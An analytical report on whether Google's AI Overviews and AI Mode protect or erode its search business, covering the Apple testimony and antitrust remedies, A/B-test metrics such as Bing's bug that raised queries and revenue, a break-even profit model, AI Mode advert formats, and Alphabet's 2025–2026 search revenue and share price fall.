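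On 7 May, Eddy Cue, Apple's senior vice-president of services, testified about searches in Safari. "Last month, our search volume actually went down," he said, according to MLex, and he said that this had not happened in more than two decades. He attributed the drop to people using ChatGPT and Perplexity, a smaller company whose product answers questions with cited sources. Alphabet's shares fell sharply.

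Google replied within a day that it continued to see "overall query growth in Search", including more queries from Apple's devices and platforms, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Back On 'AI Hurting Search' Testimony*. Search Engine Land's *Google searches in Apple's Safari fall for first time in 22 years* pointed out that the statement did not mention Safari. Both companies could be right. iPhone owners can also search through the Google app, in Chrome or with the camera using Lens. If people had moved from Safari to these, Safari's count would fall while Google's total from Apple devices rose, even if chatbots had taken no searches.

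Cue's account has other weaknesses. It covered a single month, and he inferred the cause of the decline. Google, which had called him as a witness, was paying Apple about $20 billion a year, and the remedies under discussion could have ended those payments. Evans (2025), a technology analyst, noted that this gave Cue a motive to argue that the market was already competitive. Mehta accepted that the decline had occurred, and described it as "perhaps" due to chatbots in his findings of fact and "likely" due to them in his legal conclusions.

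In his opinion of 2 September 2025, Mehta treated chatbots as partial rivals to search engines. He found that they could not yet replace search engines, partly because people did not use them much for commercial or navigational queries. Chatbots could also do things that search engines could not, such as write computer code. But both products could meet a wide range of information needs, so chatbots were a potential threat to Google's dominance. Google had objected that chatbots were not part of the markets in the case, even though it also wanted the court to recognize how fierce the competition from AI was.

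The remedies followed from this view. Mehta barred Google from exclusive distribution contracts for the Gemini app as well as for Search, and widened the definition of a competitor so that companies like OpenAI could qualify for some of Google's search data. He refused to make Google sell Chrome or stop paying partners for placement. He wrote that Google had not used Chrome to carry out its illegal restraints, and that a ban on payments would have hurt the companies that received them. Bloomberg Law's *Google Saved From Breakup in Antitrust Case by AI Threat* (2025) credits the threat from AI for this leniency. Mehta did write that the emergence of generative AI had "changed the course of this case", but his stated reasons for the two refusals were narrower.

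Mehta settled the details of the judgment on 5 December 2025, in a second *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) from the US District Court for the District of Columbia. The judgment lasts six years, according to Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025). Tech Policy Press reported that Google had already said it planned to appeal the original monopoly finding.

### A threat averted or a threat overstated

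Google's own measurements showed little damage at the time it acted. *Are LLMs impacting Search usage?* (2024), an internal Google study from May of that year, compared people who had adopted the Gemini app with people who had not, and found no statistically significant effect on their use of Search on mobile phones. The study is limited evidence about ChatGPT's effect, because ChatGPT had far more users and, according to an economist who testified for Google, probably received most of its queries on desktop computers. But in the October notes, one executive also said that the company's analysis kept showing no loss of search or advertising traffic, though she thought a loss was inevitable.

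Google therefore seems to have acted on a forecast. That is defensible given the payoff table, since a company that waits for proof may find its users have already changed their habits. If so, nobody can confirm the threat by looking for a fall in traffic before AI Overviews arrived.

In March 2025 Google estimated that ChatGPT received 1.2 billion queries a day and the Gemini app about 140 million. ChatGPT's total was roughly an eighth of the 10 billion daily searches that Microsoft's investors had used in their calculations two years earlier. Many of the ChatGPT queries were requests for essays, images or code that people would not normally look for on a search engine, so the share that competed with Google was smaller. Google's estimate does not count those requests separately.

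Since then Google's searches have kept growing, and Pichai has told investors that the growth is the fastest in five years. Google would see growth if AI answers had kept people who would otherwise have left, but also if chatbots had mostly added new kinds of use and few people had ever been about to leave. ChatGPT's popularity does not show which explanation is right, because a person can use it every day and still search as often as before.

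Comparing countries would help more than a worldwide total. Google brought AI Overviews to nine European countries in March 2025 but did not launch them in France until July 2026, although people in France could use ChatGPT throughout. If searches per person in France fell behind those in its neighbours during those sixteen months, AI answers were probably keeping users on Google. If France kept pace, the threat was probably smaller than Google feared, at least over that period. Google has the query counts needed for this comparison.

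## How do search companies judge whether AI answers succeed?

Search companies usually test a change to the results page on a small share of users before releasing it to everyone. They compare those users' behaviour with that of users who see the old page, and decide whether to go ahead largely on the basis of a few metrics. Microsoft has published a good deal about how it did this for Bing. Google has published much less about its tests of AI answers, so outsiders mostly rely on its executives' short statements to investors.

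### How a test works

Suppose a search engine is considering AI answers for questions about home heating. It can run an A/B test, which splits users at random into two groups. The control group sees the existing page and the treatment group sees the page with the AI answer, and each person stays in the same group across visits. Because the split is random, the groups should have much the same mix of ages, interests and habits. If the treatment group then behaves differently, the AI answer is probably the cause.

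Two groups never behave exactly alike, so the company also has to work out how large a difference chance could produce. By the usual standard, about one test in twenty will show a statistically significant difference even when both groups see identical pages. In *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, a 2012 Microsoft paper, Kohavi, Deng and colleagues recommend continuously running tests of identical pages to check that the testing system works.

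A blog post by Bing (2013) describes the scale of Microsoft's experiments. Microsoft started with a small experiment, then extended the change to about 10% of users. Comparing them with a control group of another 10% for two weeks meant processing about four terabytes of data. Microsoft often found that an experiment had unintentionally moved revenue up or down by 1%, which is one reason it wanted to test everything.

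Most ideas fail when tested. Kohavi and colleagues report that only a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the metrics they were meant to improve. They also cite an estimate that Google ran about 12,000 randomised experiments in 2009 and that about 10% led to changes in the business.

Users rarely know that they are in a test. In December 2025 Google began letting some mobile users move straight from an AI Overview into AI Mode, and it made this standard the next month. It is less clear whether a test explains an October 2026 post by a Chrome user, who said the AI Mode button had vanished from his search bar in one session but not in others. Rijo (2026) notes in *Is AI Mode doomed?* that nobody else had reported it and Google had not commented.

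### What the metrics measure

Before a test starts, the company has to choose the measure that will decide the result, which Kohavi and colleagues call the Overall Evaluation Criterion. It can be as simple as average revenue per user, which Microsoft used for its property website because the site's "Find a home" box sent visitors to partner sites for a fee. Microsoft tested six designs, and the winner raised revenue by almost 10%.

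Search companies watch several metrics together, because the results page that earns the most money this week may drive people away over the next few years.

| Metric | What it measures | Why a rise can be hard to read |
|---|---|---|
| Queries per user | How many searches the average user makes in a given period | People may be more interested, or may need more attempts |
| Sessions per user | How many separate visits the average user makes; at Bing, 30 minutes without activity ended a session | Usually a good sign, but it changes slowly |
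| Time to success | How long a user takes to find what they wanted | Usually a bad sign, but the engine has to guess when the user succeeded |
| Abandonment | The share of searches after which the user clicks on nothing | People may have given up, or may have read the answer on the page |
| Click quality | How useful a click seems to have been, often judged by whether the user quickly returns to the results | The least useful clicks may simply have disappeared |

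AI answers make user behavior harder to interpret. Search companies often treat a click on a result followed by a long stay on the website as a sign of success. Someone who reads an AI Overview about boiling eggs and puts the phone away has succeeded without clicking, but leaves much the same record as someone who read it and gave up. Companies can look for other clues, such as whether the person soon searches for the same thing in different words, but these are less direct.

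Companies can measure speed much more easily than success. On Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), held in April, Google said it had cut search latency, the wait for the results page, by more than 35% over five years while adding AI features. Kohavi and colleagues cite research from Amazon, Google and Microsoft in which delays of a few hundred milliseconds hurt both revenue and the user's experience. But time to success also includes reading the answer, deciding whether to trust it and, for some people, checking it against the links below.

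### The Bing bug that raised queries and revenue

Two of the main long-term goals that Microsoft's executives set for Bing were its share of all searches and its revenue per search. Then a bug in an experiment caused Bing to show some users very poor results. Among those users, queries per user rose more than 10% and revenue per user rose more than 30%.

Bing's query count rose because people who could not find what they wanted searched again. They also clicked on more adverts, because the adverts looked relevant next to the bad organic results. A company that judged its tests by these two numbers would have had a reason to make its search engine worse. Kohavi and colleagues compare the gains to those of a shop that raises its prices, which takes in more money at first and then loses customers to competitors.

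To see what had gone wrong, they split the number of queries in a month into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

Very different behaviour can produce the same number of queries per user. In this table of invented figures, the bug and a real improvement both raise queries per user by 10%, while a third change lowers the number even though it brings people back more often.

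| Version of the page | Sessions per user | Queries per session | Queries per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing page | 8 | 2.5 | 20 |
| A bug makes the results worse | 8 | 2.75 | 22 |
| Better results bring people back more often | 8.8 | 2.5 | 22 |
| People return more often and need fewer searches each time | 8.4 | 2 | 16.8 |

A search company can't judge an A/B test by users per month, because it sets the size of each group. Queries per session should usually fall, since a good search engine lets people finish quickly, but a fall can also mean that people are giving up. Bing's researchers therefore wanted to reduce it only if users still completed their tasks. They made sessions per user a key part of Bing's criterion for judging tests, because satisfied people come back. They would have preferred to count tasks per user, but they had no good way to tell where one task ended and the next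 began.

Sessions per user has weaknesses too. People may put up with a worse search engine for months out of habit, so a two-week test can miss the damage. Running a test longer doesn't always help, because for several of Bing's key metrics the margin of error did not shrink over time, although in theory it should have. The researchers also had to assume that a better experience would eventually attract more users, which an A/B test cannot show. These limits matter especially for AI answers, because Google's main fear was that people would slowly take their questions to ChatGPT.

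Amazon made the mistake that the Bing team avoided. Linden (2012), commenting on the paper, recalled that pop-up adverts won A/B tests there and stayed up for months before staff could show that they were making customers less happy and reducing revenue in the long run.

A large rise in revenue can also be real. *Introduction and Motivation*, a textbook chapter that Kohavi co-wrote, describes a simple change at Bing that increased revenue by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone. The increase triggered an alert for results that look too good to be true, but repeated tests confirmed it, and the main measures of user experience did not get significantly worse. A rise in queries or revenue therefore can't be judged good or bad without other metrics.

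### What Google says about the number of searches

Most of Google's public evidence for AI answers is about the number of queries, and the company rarely reports the other metrics alongside it. The table lists Google's main claims about queries.

| Date | Google's claim | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| May and July 2025 | AI Overviews lead to over 10% more queries of the types that show them | How it defined those types and made the comparison |
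| October 2025 and July 2026 | AI Mode adds to the total number of queries | How many it adds |
| April 2026 | Queries are at an all-time high | The number of queries |
| October 2026 | Queries are growing at the fastest yearly rate in five years | The growth rate, and how much of it comes from each product |
| October 2026 | AI Mode queries are about three times longer than traditional ones | How it treated follow-up questions |

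The first claim is the most specific, because it gives a size and covers only the queries that AI Overviews are likely to affect. Google first made it for its biggest markets, such as the United States and India, and extended it to the whole world two months later. In Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025), held in October, Google said the effect had grown, especially among younger people, and attributed this to users learning that Google could answer more of their questions.

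That explanation is plausible, since people who get a good answer to a hard question may ask Google the next one too. But Bing also had an increase of over 10% when its results broke. People could search again because an AI Overview was unclear or because a good one made them curious. Some of the increase may also come from people changing how they phrase their searches. Questions are far more likely than short product searches to trigger an AI Overview, so if users start asking questions instead, queries of the types that show AI Overviews will increase even if total searches stay the same.

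The all-time high in usage is much weaker evidence that AI answers succeed. A service whose use grows by even 1% a year sets a new record every year, and Google's search business was growing long before AI Overviews. Alphabet credited AI with driving usage but gave investors no figure for what usage would have been without it.

Fast growth in searches is better evidence than a record total, because any growth can produce one. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Alphabet says AI investments push Search query growth to fastest pace*, quotes Pichai saying that Alphabet's AI investments were driving growth in queries, "including commercial queries". She notes that he gave neither the growth rate nor the total number of searches. Alphabet's results also did not show whether AI answers were prompting more follow-up searches.

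Follow-up questions could account for a good part of the growth. In the third quarter of 2025, someone comparing a heat pump with a gas boiler might have made one search and opened two websites. A year later, the same person could ask a question, read the AI Overview and type two more questions beneath it. Google has not explained how it counts a conversation, but if it counts each question, the same comparison would produce three searches instead of one.

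The World Cup is another possible cause. Pichai said in July 2026 that use of Search had reached an all-time high during the tournament, which ran into the third quarter. The same quarter of 2025 had no World Cup, so the year-on-year comparison favoured 2026. The effect may have been small, since the tournament ended on 19 July, but Google did not give a growth rate that excluded it. Visual searches may also have contributed. Kanchwala reports that Google now handles more than 50 billion of them a month, but does not say how many began in an AI product.

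### How much of AI Mode is additional

Pichai said that AI Mode was driving an "incremental increase" in queries overall, much as AI Overviews had. If so, people search more in total than they would without AI Mode, but most AI Mode queries could still be ones they would have made anyway.

Suppose people make 100 queries in AI Mode, and would have made 80 ordinary searches if it had not existed. Only 20 of the queries are incremental, and the other 80 replaced searches that would have led to a list of links. Pichai's statement would be true in this case, and also if 90 were incremental. The difference matters to publishers, who lose a chance of a visit each time an AI Mode query replaces an ordinary search. It also matters to Google, which says AI Mode searches earn less for now.

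Even the incremental queries may not represent new needs. If someone asks four questions in a conversation instead of making two ordinary searches, two of the queries are incremental, but the person may only have needed more turns to get the same information, as the Bing users did. Google could measure the effect by hiding AI Mode from a random group and comparing both total queries and sessions per user. It may well have done this, but it has not published the results.

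The length of AI Mode queries is more informative about how people use the product. A query such as "which heat pump suits a draughty house with small radiators" gives the engine more detail than "heat pump", and people probably write it because they expect the engine to understand it. But some of the difference in length arises because people with complicated questions are more likely to choose AI Mode, while someone looking for a bank's login page will stay with ordinary search. Speech also tends to be wordier than typing, and one in five AI Mode searches uses voice, images or documents, according to Kanchwala. So the comparison does not show how much longer a given person's queries become after they switch, or whether they get better answers.

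### Clicks and their quality

Google has also used clicks to argue that AI answers are good for websites. In October 2025 Alphabet told investors that Search as a whole sent billions of clicks to sites every day. The July 2026 figure was billions every week, but it covered only AI features, so it is not evidence of a fall in clicks.

The later figure is hard to judge without knowing how many people it covers. "Billions" of clicks a week could mean two billion, which is less than one for each of the 2.5 billion people who see AI Overviews in a month, or nine billion, which is between three and four each. Google did not say whether it counted links to YouTube, which AI Overviews cite often. More importantly, a click on a link inside an AI Overview may replace a click on an organic result further down, sometimes to the same page. To find the effect on websites, Google would have to compare total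 clicks from results pages with an AI answer to total clicks from similar results pages without one.

In August 2025 Google said that total organic clicks from Search were "relatively stable", that their average quality had risen, and that it was sending slightly more "quality clicks" than a year earlier. It defined quality clicks as those after which the user does not quickly return to the results. Google reasons that people who only want a quick fact can now get it from the AI answer, so those who do click are more interested in the website.

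Average click quality can rise because poor clicks disappear. For example, a gardening website might get 100 visitors, 40 of whom leave at once. If an AI answer then satisfies most of the people who would have left, the site might get 75 visitors, 18 of whom leave at once. The share who stay has risen from 60% to 76%, but the number who stay has fallen from 60 to 57. If Google is right that the number of quality clicks rose slightly, this pattern didn't hold across Search as a whole, though it could still have held for particular websites. Google gave no figures with the claim, so nobody outside the company can check it.

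Even if total clicks were stable, each search may have sent fewer people to websites, because Google was also reporting more searches over the same period. If 100 searches led to 50 clicks one year and 110 searches led to 50 clicks the next, the click rate would fall from 50% to about 45%. This would reconcile Google's statement with some of the studies that found fewer clicks on pages with an AI answer.

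A quick return to the results is also an imperfect sign of a bad click. Someone looking for a shop's opening hours may find them in three seconds and go back satisfied, while someone else may spend five minutes on a badly organised page without finding anything. Click counts can be misleading too. Kohavi and colleagues describe a test in which extra code made pages respond slightly more slowly after a click, yet users seemed to click more, probably because the delay gave the tracking software longer to record each click.

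### Whether users are satisfied

Google has said less about satisfaction than about queries. When it made AI Overviews standard in the United States in May 2024, it said people in its tests had used Search more and been more satisfied, but it did not publish the questions it asked or the scores people gave. If the satisfaction figures came from the year-long trial in Search Labs, the respondents were volunteers, who were probably more enthusiastic about AI than the people who later received the feature by default.

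On its April 2026 earnings call, Alphabet told investors that people "love" AI Mode and AI Overviews and that "they're coming back to Search more". The second part is the closest Google has come to a claim about sessions per user, the metric that the Bing team trusted most. If Google found this by comparing randomly assigned groups of users, it is much better evidence for AI answers than any of its query totals. But Google gave no number or method, and Agarwal and Sen found in a field experiment that hiding the answers did not change how often people searched.

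## Do AI answers make or lose advertising money?

Google says that AI answers lead people to search more, but extra searches help its profits only if they earn more than the answers cost. The costs are computing and any advertising revenue lost because people who read an answer click on fewer adverts. Google publishes neither amount, and Alphabet groups AI Overviews, AI Mode and ordinary search under one heading in its accounts. Outsiders can still estimate how much extra searching Google would need to break even under different assumptions, then check which assumptions fit the published figures.

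### A model of the profit

One unit of money in the model is what an average search earned before AI answers. If 100 searches used to bring in $5, one unit is five cents. All the values in this table are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| g | Growth in queries that the answers cause | To be worked out |
| m | What a new query earns, compared with an average old one | 0.5 |
| f | Share of queries with an AI answer | 0.4 |
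| d | Advertising revenue lost on each old query that now has an answer | 0.05 |
| k | Cost of producing one answer | 0.02 |

profit change = g·m − f·d − (1 + g)·f·k

g·m is what the new searches earn, f·d is the advertising revenue that Google loses on the old ones, and the rest is the cost of the answers, which Google pays on both new and old searches. The result is a share of the old search revenue, so 0.01 means a gain of 1%.

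Out of every 100 old searches, 40 now have an AI answer. Google loses 2 units of advertising on them (40 × 0.05) and spends 0.8 units on computing (40 × 0.02), so it needs 2.8 units from new searches to break even. Each new search earns 0.5 units, less a little for its own answer, so Google needs about 5.7 new searches for every 100 old ones, or 5.7% more queries. The next table changes one input at a time.

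| Change to the inputs | Query growth needed to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 5.7% |
| New queries earn 0.2 units instead of 0.5 | 14.6% |
| The answers cause no loss of advertising revenue | 1.6% |
| An answer costs 30% less | 5.2% |
| An answer costs 0.4 units instead of 0.02 | 53% |

If AI answers reduce ad revenue from existing searches, Google needs extra searches to make up the loss, and how many depends on what people search for. People who search more because Google now answers harder questions may mostly ask things like why leaves turn red, and few advertisers want to pay to appear beside those. Google would then need far more extra searches than if people were asking which boots to buy.

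The model can also include Google's claim that AI Overviews lead to over 10% more queries of the types that show them. If those types make up 40% of all queries, a 10% increase in them adds 4% to the total. With the invented inputs, Google still loses about 0.8% of its old search revenue. With the same 4% increase, it would gain about 1.2% if the answers caused no loss of advertising revenue. So a company could truthfully report that people search more even though it is making less money.

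The formula leaves out the search revenue that Google shares with partners such as Apple, so a new search in Safari adds less to profit than the formula implies. Growth (g) means growth compared with a page without AI answers, not with last year. In 2023, Google feared losing users to ChatGPT. If AI answers keep users who would otherwise have left, their searches count towards g even if the total number of searches stays flat.

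### What AI Overviews earn

In 2025, Google told investors that AI Overviews earned advertising revenue at "approximately the same rate" as before, and it repeated this on Alphabet's October 2025 earnings call. This is Google's main public statement about d. If Google was comparing the same kinds of query with and without an AI Overview, d is close to zero and the answers need only a little extra searching to pay for themselves.

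The claim is plausible because most searches have never carried adverts, so an AI answer cannot reduce the advertising revenue from them. An analyst on Alphabet's April 2026 call put the share of searches with adverts at about 20%, and Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, did not dispute the figure. If a fifth of searches bring in all the money, each of those earns 5 units on average. Suppose one in ten of the searches with an AI answer used to carry adverts, and the answer cuts what those adverts earn by a tenth. The average loss across all searches with an answer is then 0.05 units (0.1 × 5 × 0.1), the value in the model.

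Google also decides which searches show AI answers, and Grossman and colleagues found that the answers rarely appear on short product searches, which carry the most valuable adverts. In Agarwal and Sen's field experiment, hiding the answers did not change clicks on adverts, which independently supports Google's claim.

But "the same rate" could be an average of gains and losses. Google may earn less from searches where the answer pushes adverts down the page, and more from searches where it has found a new place for one. The statement also doesn't include the cost of the answers or apply to AI Mode, which removes the page of links that most of Google's search adverts were designed for.

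### What an answer costs

In early 2023, when Microsoft launched the new Bing, OpenAI had mentioned a cost of a couple of cents per query. If an average search earns five cents, a two-cent answer uses up 40% of that revenue (0.4 units). At that cost, Google would need 53% more searches to break even in the model. No search engine of its size could expect such an increase, so a cautious company had a good financial reason to wait.

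The cost has fallen since, though Google has not said how far. In April 2026 Alphabet told investors that it had cut the cost of "core AI responses" by more than 30% since upgrading AI Overviews and AI Mode to Gemini 3. Google did not say whether Gemini 3 initially cost more or less to run than the model it replaced. If it cost more, part of the 30% cut only offset that increase.

A lower cost per answer does not always reduce Google's total cost. If each answer costs 30% less, the total returns to its original level once Google produces 43% more answers. AI Mode queries in the United States were more than doubling every quarter in its first year.

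The accounting cost may also be too low. Pichai told analysts on the same call that Google was short of computing capacity and that its cloud business, which rents out computers and AI models, would have earned more if it had been able to meet demand. While the shortage lasts, Google can't rent out the chips it uses to write AI Overviews, so the real cost of an answer includes the lost cloud revenue.

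None of this had visibly hurt profits by the spring of 2026. In the first quarter, operating income at Google Services, the division that contains Search, YouTube, Android and subscriptions, rose 24% on revenue that rose 16%. Its operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs, was 45.3%, about three percentage points higher than a year before, based on those growth rates. The division is much wider than search, so savings elsewhere could hide a rising bill for AI answers. Still, a large loss on AI answers would be hard to reconcile with a rising margin.

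### Where the adverts go

Google has several ways to raise m and lower d, most of which involve finding new places for adverts. According to its documentation for advertisers, adverts can appear above, below or inside an AI Overview. Those above and below work much as they always have. An advert inside the answer has to fit both the query and the text the language model has written.

The second condition makes more searches valuable to advertisers. Someone who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds has not mentioned buying anything, and a shop that sells lawn spreaders may never have thought of bidding on that query. The AI Overview might recommend an autumn feed and explain that a spreader applies it evenly. Google can then show an advert for a spreader next to that advice, just as the reader learns that spreaders exist, so an informational query becomes a commercial one without a second search.

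It also gives Google a reason to prefer answers that mention things to buy. No one outside the company knows whether this influences what the model writes.

AI Mode has no list of links for adverts to sit beside, so Google has had to design formats for it.

| Format | What the user sees | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsored listings | Labelled products alongside the generated answer | First in the United States, then ten more countries from October 2026 |
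| Multi-turn adverts | Sponsored results after a follow-up question | United States, October 2026 |
| Direct Offers | A special offer from a shop | Pilot, with Gap, L'Oréal and Chewy among the companies signed up by April 2026 |
| Retailer listings | Shops that sell a product the answer has recommended | Under test in April 2026 |
| Conversational discovery adverts | An advert that responds to the user's question | Announced in May 2026 |
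| Sponsored recommendations | A paid suggestion within the generated answer | Announced in May 2026 |

Google hopes the retailer format will keep the answer and the advert apart. AI Mode already recommends products without payment. In the test, a person who asks about walking boots gets the same recommendations, and shops pay to appear as places to buy them. This is easier to defend than selling the recommendations themselves, though the sponsored recommendations Google announced in May come closer to that. Sood (2026), in *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*, notes that Google has promised clear labels to separate adverts from ordinary recommendations.

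The multi-turn format lets Google show adverts later in a conversation. People often start with a vague question and ask something more specific by the fourth, such as "which of those comes in a wide fitting?". If adverts appeared only after the first question, Google would miss the point at which the person was closest to buying.

On 28 October 2026 Google announced what Schindler called the first global launch of adverts in AI Mode. *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries* (Schwartz, 2026) lists the launch countries as Australia, Canada, India, Kenya, Malaysia, New Zealand, Nigeria, Pakistan, the Philippines and Singapore, with Brazil, Mexico and Britain to follow before the end of the year. Most countries with AI Mode still had no adverts in it, so Google stopped earning anything there from ordinary searches that moved to AI Mode.

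Google automatically enters advertisers' Search, Shopping and Performance Max campaigns into AI Mode, and Rijo (2026) reports in *Advertisers in 10 more countries can't opt out of Google's AI Mode* that they cannot opt out. Performance Max campaigns let Google's software choose where an advert runs. Automatic entry suits Google because AI Mode starts with the existing customers of ordinary search, whereas new advertising space would sell cheaply if only a few volunteers bid for it.

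The early results Google has shared are favourable but limited. *Google розширює пошукову рекламу зі штучним інтелектом по всьому світу* (Сизов, 2026), on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, quotes Schindler as saying that people already click on sponsored product listings in AI Mode about as often as on unpaid ones. That suggests users don't avoid the adverts, but it doesn't show that the adverts earn much. People may seldom click on either kind, and product listings are the format most likely to do well.

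Google is also preparing to earn money from purchases. Ulta Beauty, an American cosmetics chain, began letting people complete purchases inside AI Mode in April 2026. Schindler told analysts that "interesting advertising models" become possible once shops have space to present themselves in such a shopping process. He also expected formats that work in AI Mode to transfer to the Gemini app, which then had no adverts.

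### Search revenue in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, when AI Overviews reached 200 countries, Google's search revenue growth rose from 10% in the first quarter to 17% in the fourth. Growth should have weakened if AI answers had been reducing advertising revenue from the start. The figures below are for "Google Search and other", the line in Alphabet's accounts that includes search adverts.

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on a year earlier |
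|---|---|---|
| First, 2025 | $50.7 billion | 10% |
| Second, 2025 | $54.2 billion | 12% |
| Third, 2025 | $56.6 billion | 14.5% |
| Fourth, 2025 | $63.1 billion | 17% |
| First, 2026 | $60.4 billion | 19% |
| Second, 2026 | $63.3 billion | 17% |
| Third, 2026 | $63.35 billion | 12% |

Search Engine Journal's *Google Q3 Report* says that on the October 2025 earnings call, Google argued that AI features were expanding the use of search, not cannibalising it, and that commercial queries were also growing.

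The record rules out a large early loss but does not show that AI answers caused the growth. Google was also using AI to choose and price adverts, which would have raised revenue even on pages without AI answers. Schindler said in April 2026 that Google had made more than 20 improvements over the past year to the software that sets bids for advertisers, and that it makes hundreds of changes to search and advertising every quarter. He named retail, finance and health as the industries that contributed most, and said the strong results had no single cause. When Alphabet says that AI is driving search revenue, it may mean the answers, the advertising software or both.

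Exchange rates also raised the reported figures. Alphabet earns much of its money in other currencies, so when the dollar weakens, the same foreign sales are worth more in dollars. Alphabet's total revenue rose 22% in the first quarter of 2026, or 19% at constant exchange rates. In the second quarter, according to PPC Land, it rose 24%, or 23% at constant exchange rates.

If exchange rates affected search about as much as they affected the whole company, search grew by roughly 16% in both quarters excluding currency gains, and the apparent slowdown from 19% to 17% disappears. Losing the last point of currency gains would explain only one point of the later five-point fall to 12%. To explain the other four, exchange rates would have had to turn sharply against Google over the summer.

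The choice of comparison explains more of the slowdown. Search revenue grew 14.5% in the third quarter of 2025, up from 12% the quarter before, so growth in the third quarter of 2026 was measured from a higher base. Compared with the same quarter two years earlier, revenue was up about 31% in both the first and second quarters of 2026 and about 28% in the third, which makes the slowdown about half as large. Growth still slowed, since search revenue rose by more than $2 billion between the second and third quarters of 2025 but hardly at all between the same quarters of 2026.

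### Fewer extra clicks at the same price

Alphabet's quarterly filing separates the number of clicks on adverts from their price. Rijo reports that paid clicks grew by 11% over the first nine months of 2026 but by only 8% in the third quarter, while the average price of a click rose 4% in both periods. The weakness was therefore in the number of clicks. The nine-month figure implies that clicks grew by about 12.5% in the first half of the year.

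In the same quarter, Google reported its fastest growth in queries for five years. If queries grew faster than in the first half while paid clicks grew more slowly, the growth rate of advert clicks per search must have fallen by at least four or five percentage points.

AI Mode would produce this pattern, with many more searches and few adverts to click on. So would the World Cup, because people looking up scores are not shopping. The mix of countries also matters. In its filing for the third quarter of 2025, Alphabet warned investors to expect fluctuations in paid clicks and in how much it earns from users, and listed growing use in developing economies among the things that would affect its results. The paid-click figures also cover adverts outside search, in Gmail, Google Maps and the Google Play app store.

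Click prices give little support to the idea that AI answers are making adverts more valuable. In theory, AI answers could make a click worth more by putting off people who were only browsing. If one visitor in sixteen then bought boots instead of one in twenty, a shop that makes £40 a pair could afford to pay £2.50 for a click instead of £2. But if this were happening on a large scale, the price of a click should have risen faster as AI answers spread, and it rose at the same 4% throughout.

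### The fall in the share price

Schindler told investors on 28 October 2026 that lower earnings from AI Mode were holding back growth in search revenue. A report from The Register, carried in Slashdot's *Google Struggling to Make AI Mode Searches Pay* (2026), gives this as the cause of the slowdown. Southern's *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* (2026) more cautiously describes it as one of the reasons Google gave. It was the first quarter of the slowdown that Google had linked to an AI product.

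The next day Alphabet's main class of shares fell 12.6%, to $283.82. Rijo calls it the shares' worst day since the company began trading in 2004, and puts the loss in market value at $482 billion. That is more than seven times what search earned in the quarter.

Investors also had other bad news to react to. Huamani (2026), in *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*, reports that total revenue was slightly below forecasts and that earnings per share were $2.12, when analysts had expected about $3.01. The company had spent $51.4 billion on capital investment in that quarter alone, and it repeated that this spending, mostly on data centres and their machines, would "increase significantly" in 2027. But David Wagner, a fund manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, pointed to search, telling Huamani that in a market worried about AI cannibalising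 the business, investors "need to see Search accelerating, not decelerating".

The fall in Alphabet's net income, from $34.98 billion to $26.17 billion, is weak evidence about how search is doing. Xinhua attributes most of the fall to Alphabet's investments in other companies, which lost $8.66 billion after gaining $10.73 billion a year earlier. The Register suggested that infrastructure spending was the cause, but operating income, which excludes investment gains and losses, rose 30%.

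The share price therefore reflects how worried investors were about Google as a whole. It can't measure how much money AI Mode was losing, which the people selling the shares did not know.

### Are most AI Mode queries additional?

In response to this worry, Schindler said that many AI Mode queries are "upper funnel", meaning early and exploratory. Marketers picture shopping as a funnel because many people start by looking around and only a few end up buying. He also said that most AI Mode queries are incremental and would create more opportunities to earn money over time.

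Google named AI Mode as a reason for slower growth in total revenue, so some AI Mode queries must have replaced searches that earned more. If all of them had been searches people would not otherwise have made, they would have lowered average revenue per query, but total revenue would have stayed the same or risen.

A "majority" leaves room for that. Imagine 100 AI Mode queries, of which 60 are additional and 40 replace ordinary searches that earned 1 unit each. Google loses 40 units from ordinary search, so AI Mode has to earn 0.4 units per query to make up for it. If it earns only 0.2, Google is 20 units worse off, although most of the queries are new. The break-even point is simply the share of queries that are replacements:

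break-even earnings of an AI Mode query = share that are replacements × what a replaced search earned

If Schindler is right on both counts, this limits what AI Mode could have been earning. More than half of its queries were incremental, so fewer than half replaced other searches. AI Mode could therefore have reduced revenue only if its average query earned less than half as much as the searches it replaced. Those searches may not have been typical. If the people who moved over mostly had shopping questions, Google lost searches that earned more than most, and AI Mode could still have been earning a fair amount per query compared with an ordinary search.

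Counting queries also understates how many ordinary searches AI Mode replaces, because people ask more questions in a conversation. If someone asks AI Mode eight questions about heat pumps instead of making three ordinary searches, five of the eight count as incremental. But Google has lost all three ordinary searches, including the last, "heat pump installers near me", which is the only one advertisers wanted.

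Schindler may only have been explaining why revenue did not grow as fast as queries, in which case AI Mode need not have replaced anything. But then something other than AI Mode would have to explain why revenue growth fell from 17% to 12%. The new queries could have created so much extra advertising space that the price of a click fell across the board, but the filing shows no sign of that, since prices rose 4%.

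AI Mode could plausibly have cost Google at most a few billion dollars a quarter. Five percentage points of growth on the $56.6 billion search earned a year earlier come to about $2.8 billion, and the strong comparison quarter probably accounts for around half of that. Such a loss would be a small part of the business, but it would grow if people kept moving to AI Mode faster than Google could sell adverts there. *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn’t Follow* (Forrester, 2026) describes AI Mode as already growing faster than its revenue.

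Google should earn more from AI Mode over time, since it carried adverts only in the United States for most of the year and is getting them elsewhere. How much more depends on whether earnings are low because adverts are missing or because of the kinds of questions people ask. More adverts would fix the first problem but do much less for the second, because few firms will pay a high price to reach people who are only browsing.

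### What advertisers say

Google's best evidence that AI helps advertisers comes from customers it chose to mention. On the April 2026 call, Schindler said the hotel group Hilton had used AI Max, which matches adverts to longer and more conversational searches, in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Hilton "captured one third more clicks for a fifth of the spend", and its average booking was worth 55% more. Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, reached 10% more searches, and 15% of those were new to its business. More than 30% of customers' spending on search adverts now goes through AI Max or Performance Max, and Schindler said these advertisers were getting more sales for the same money.

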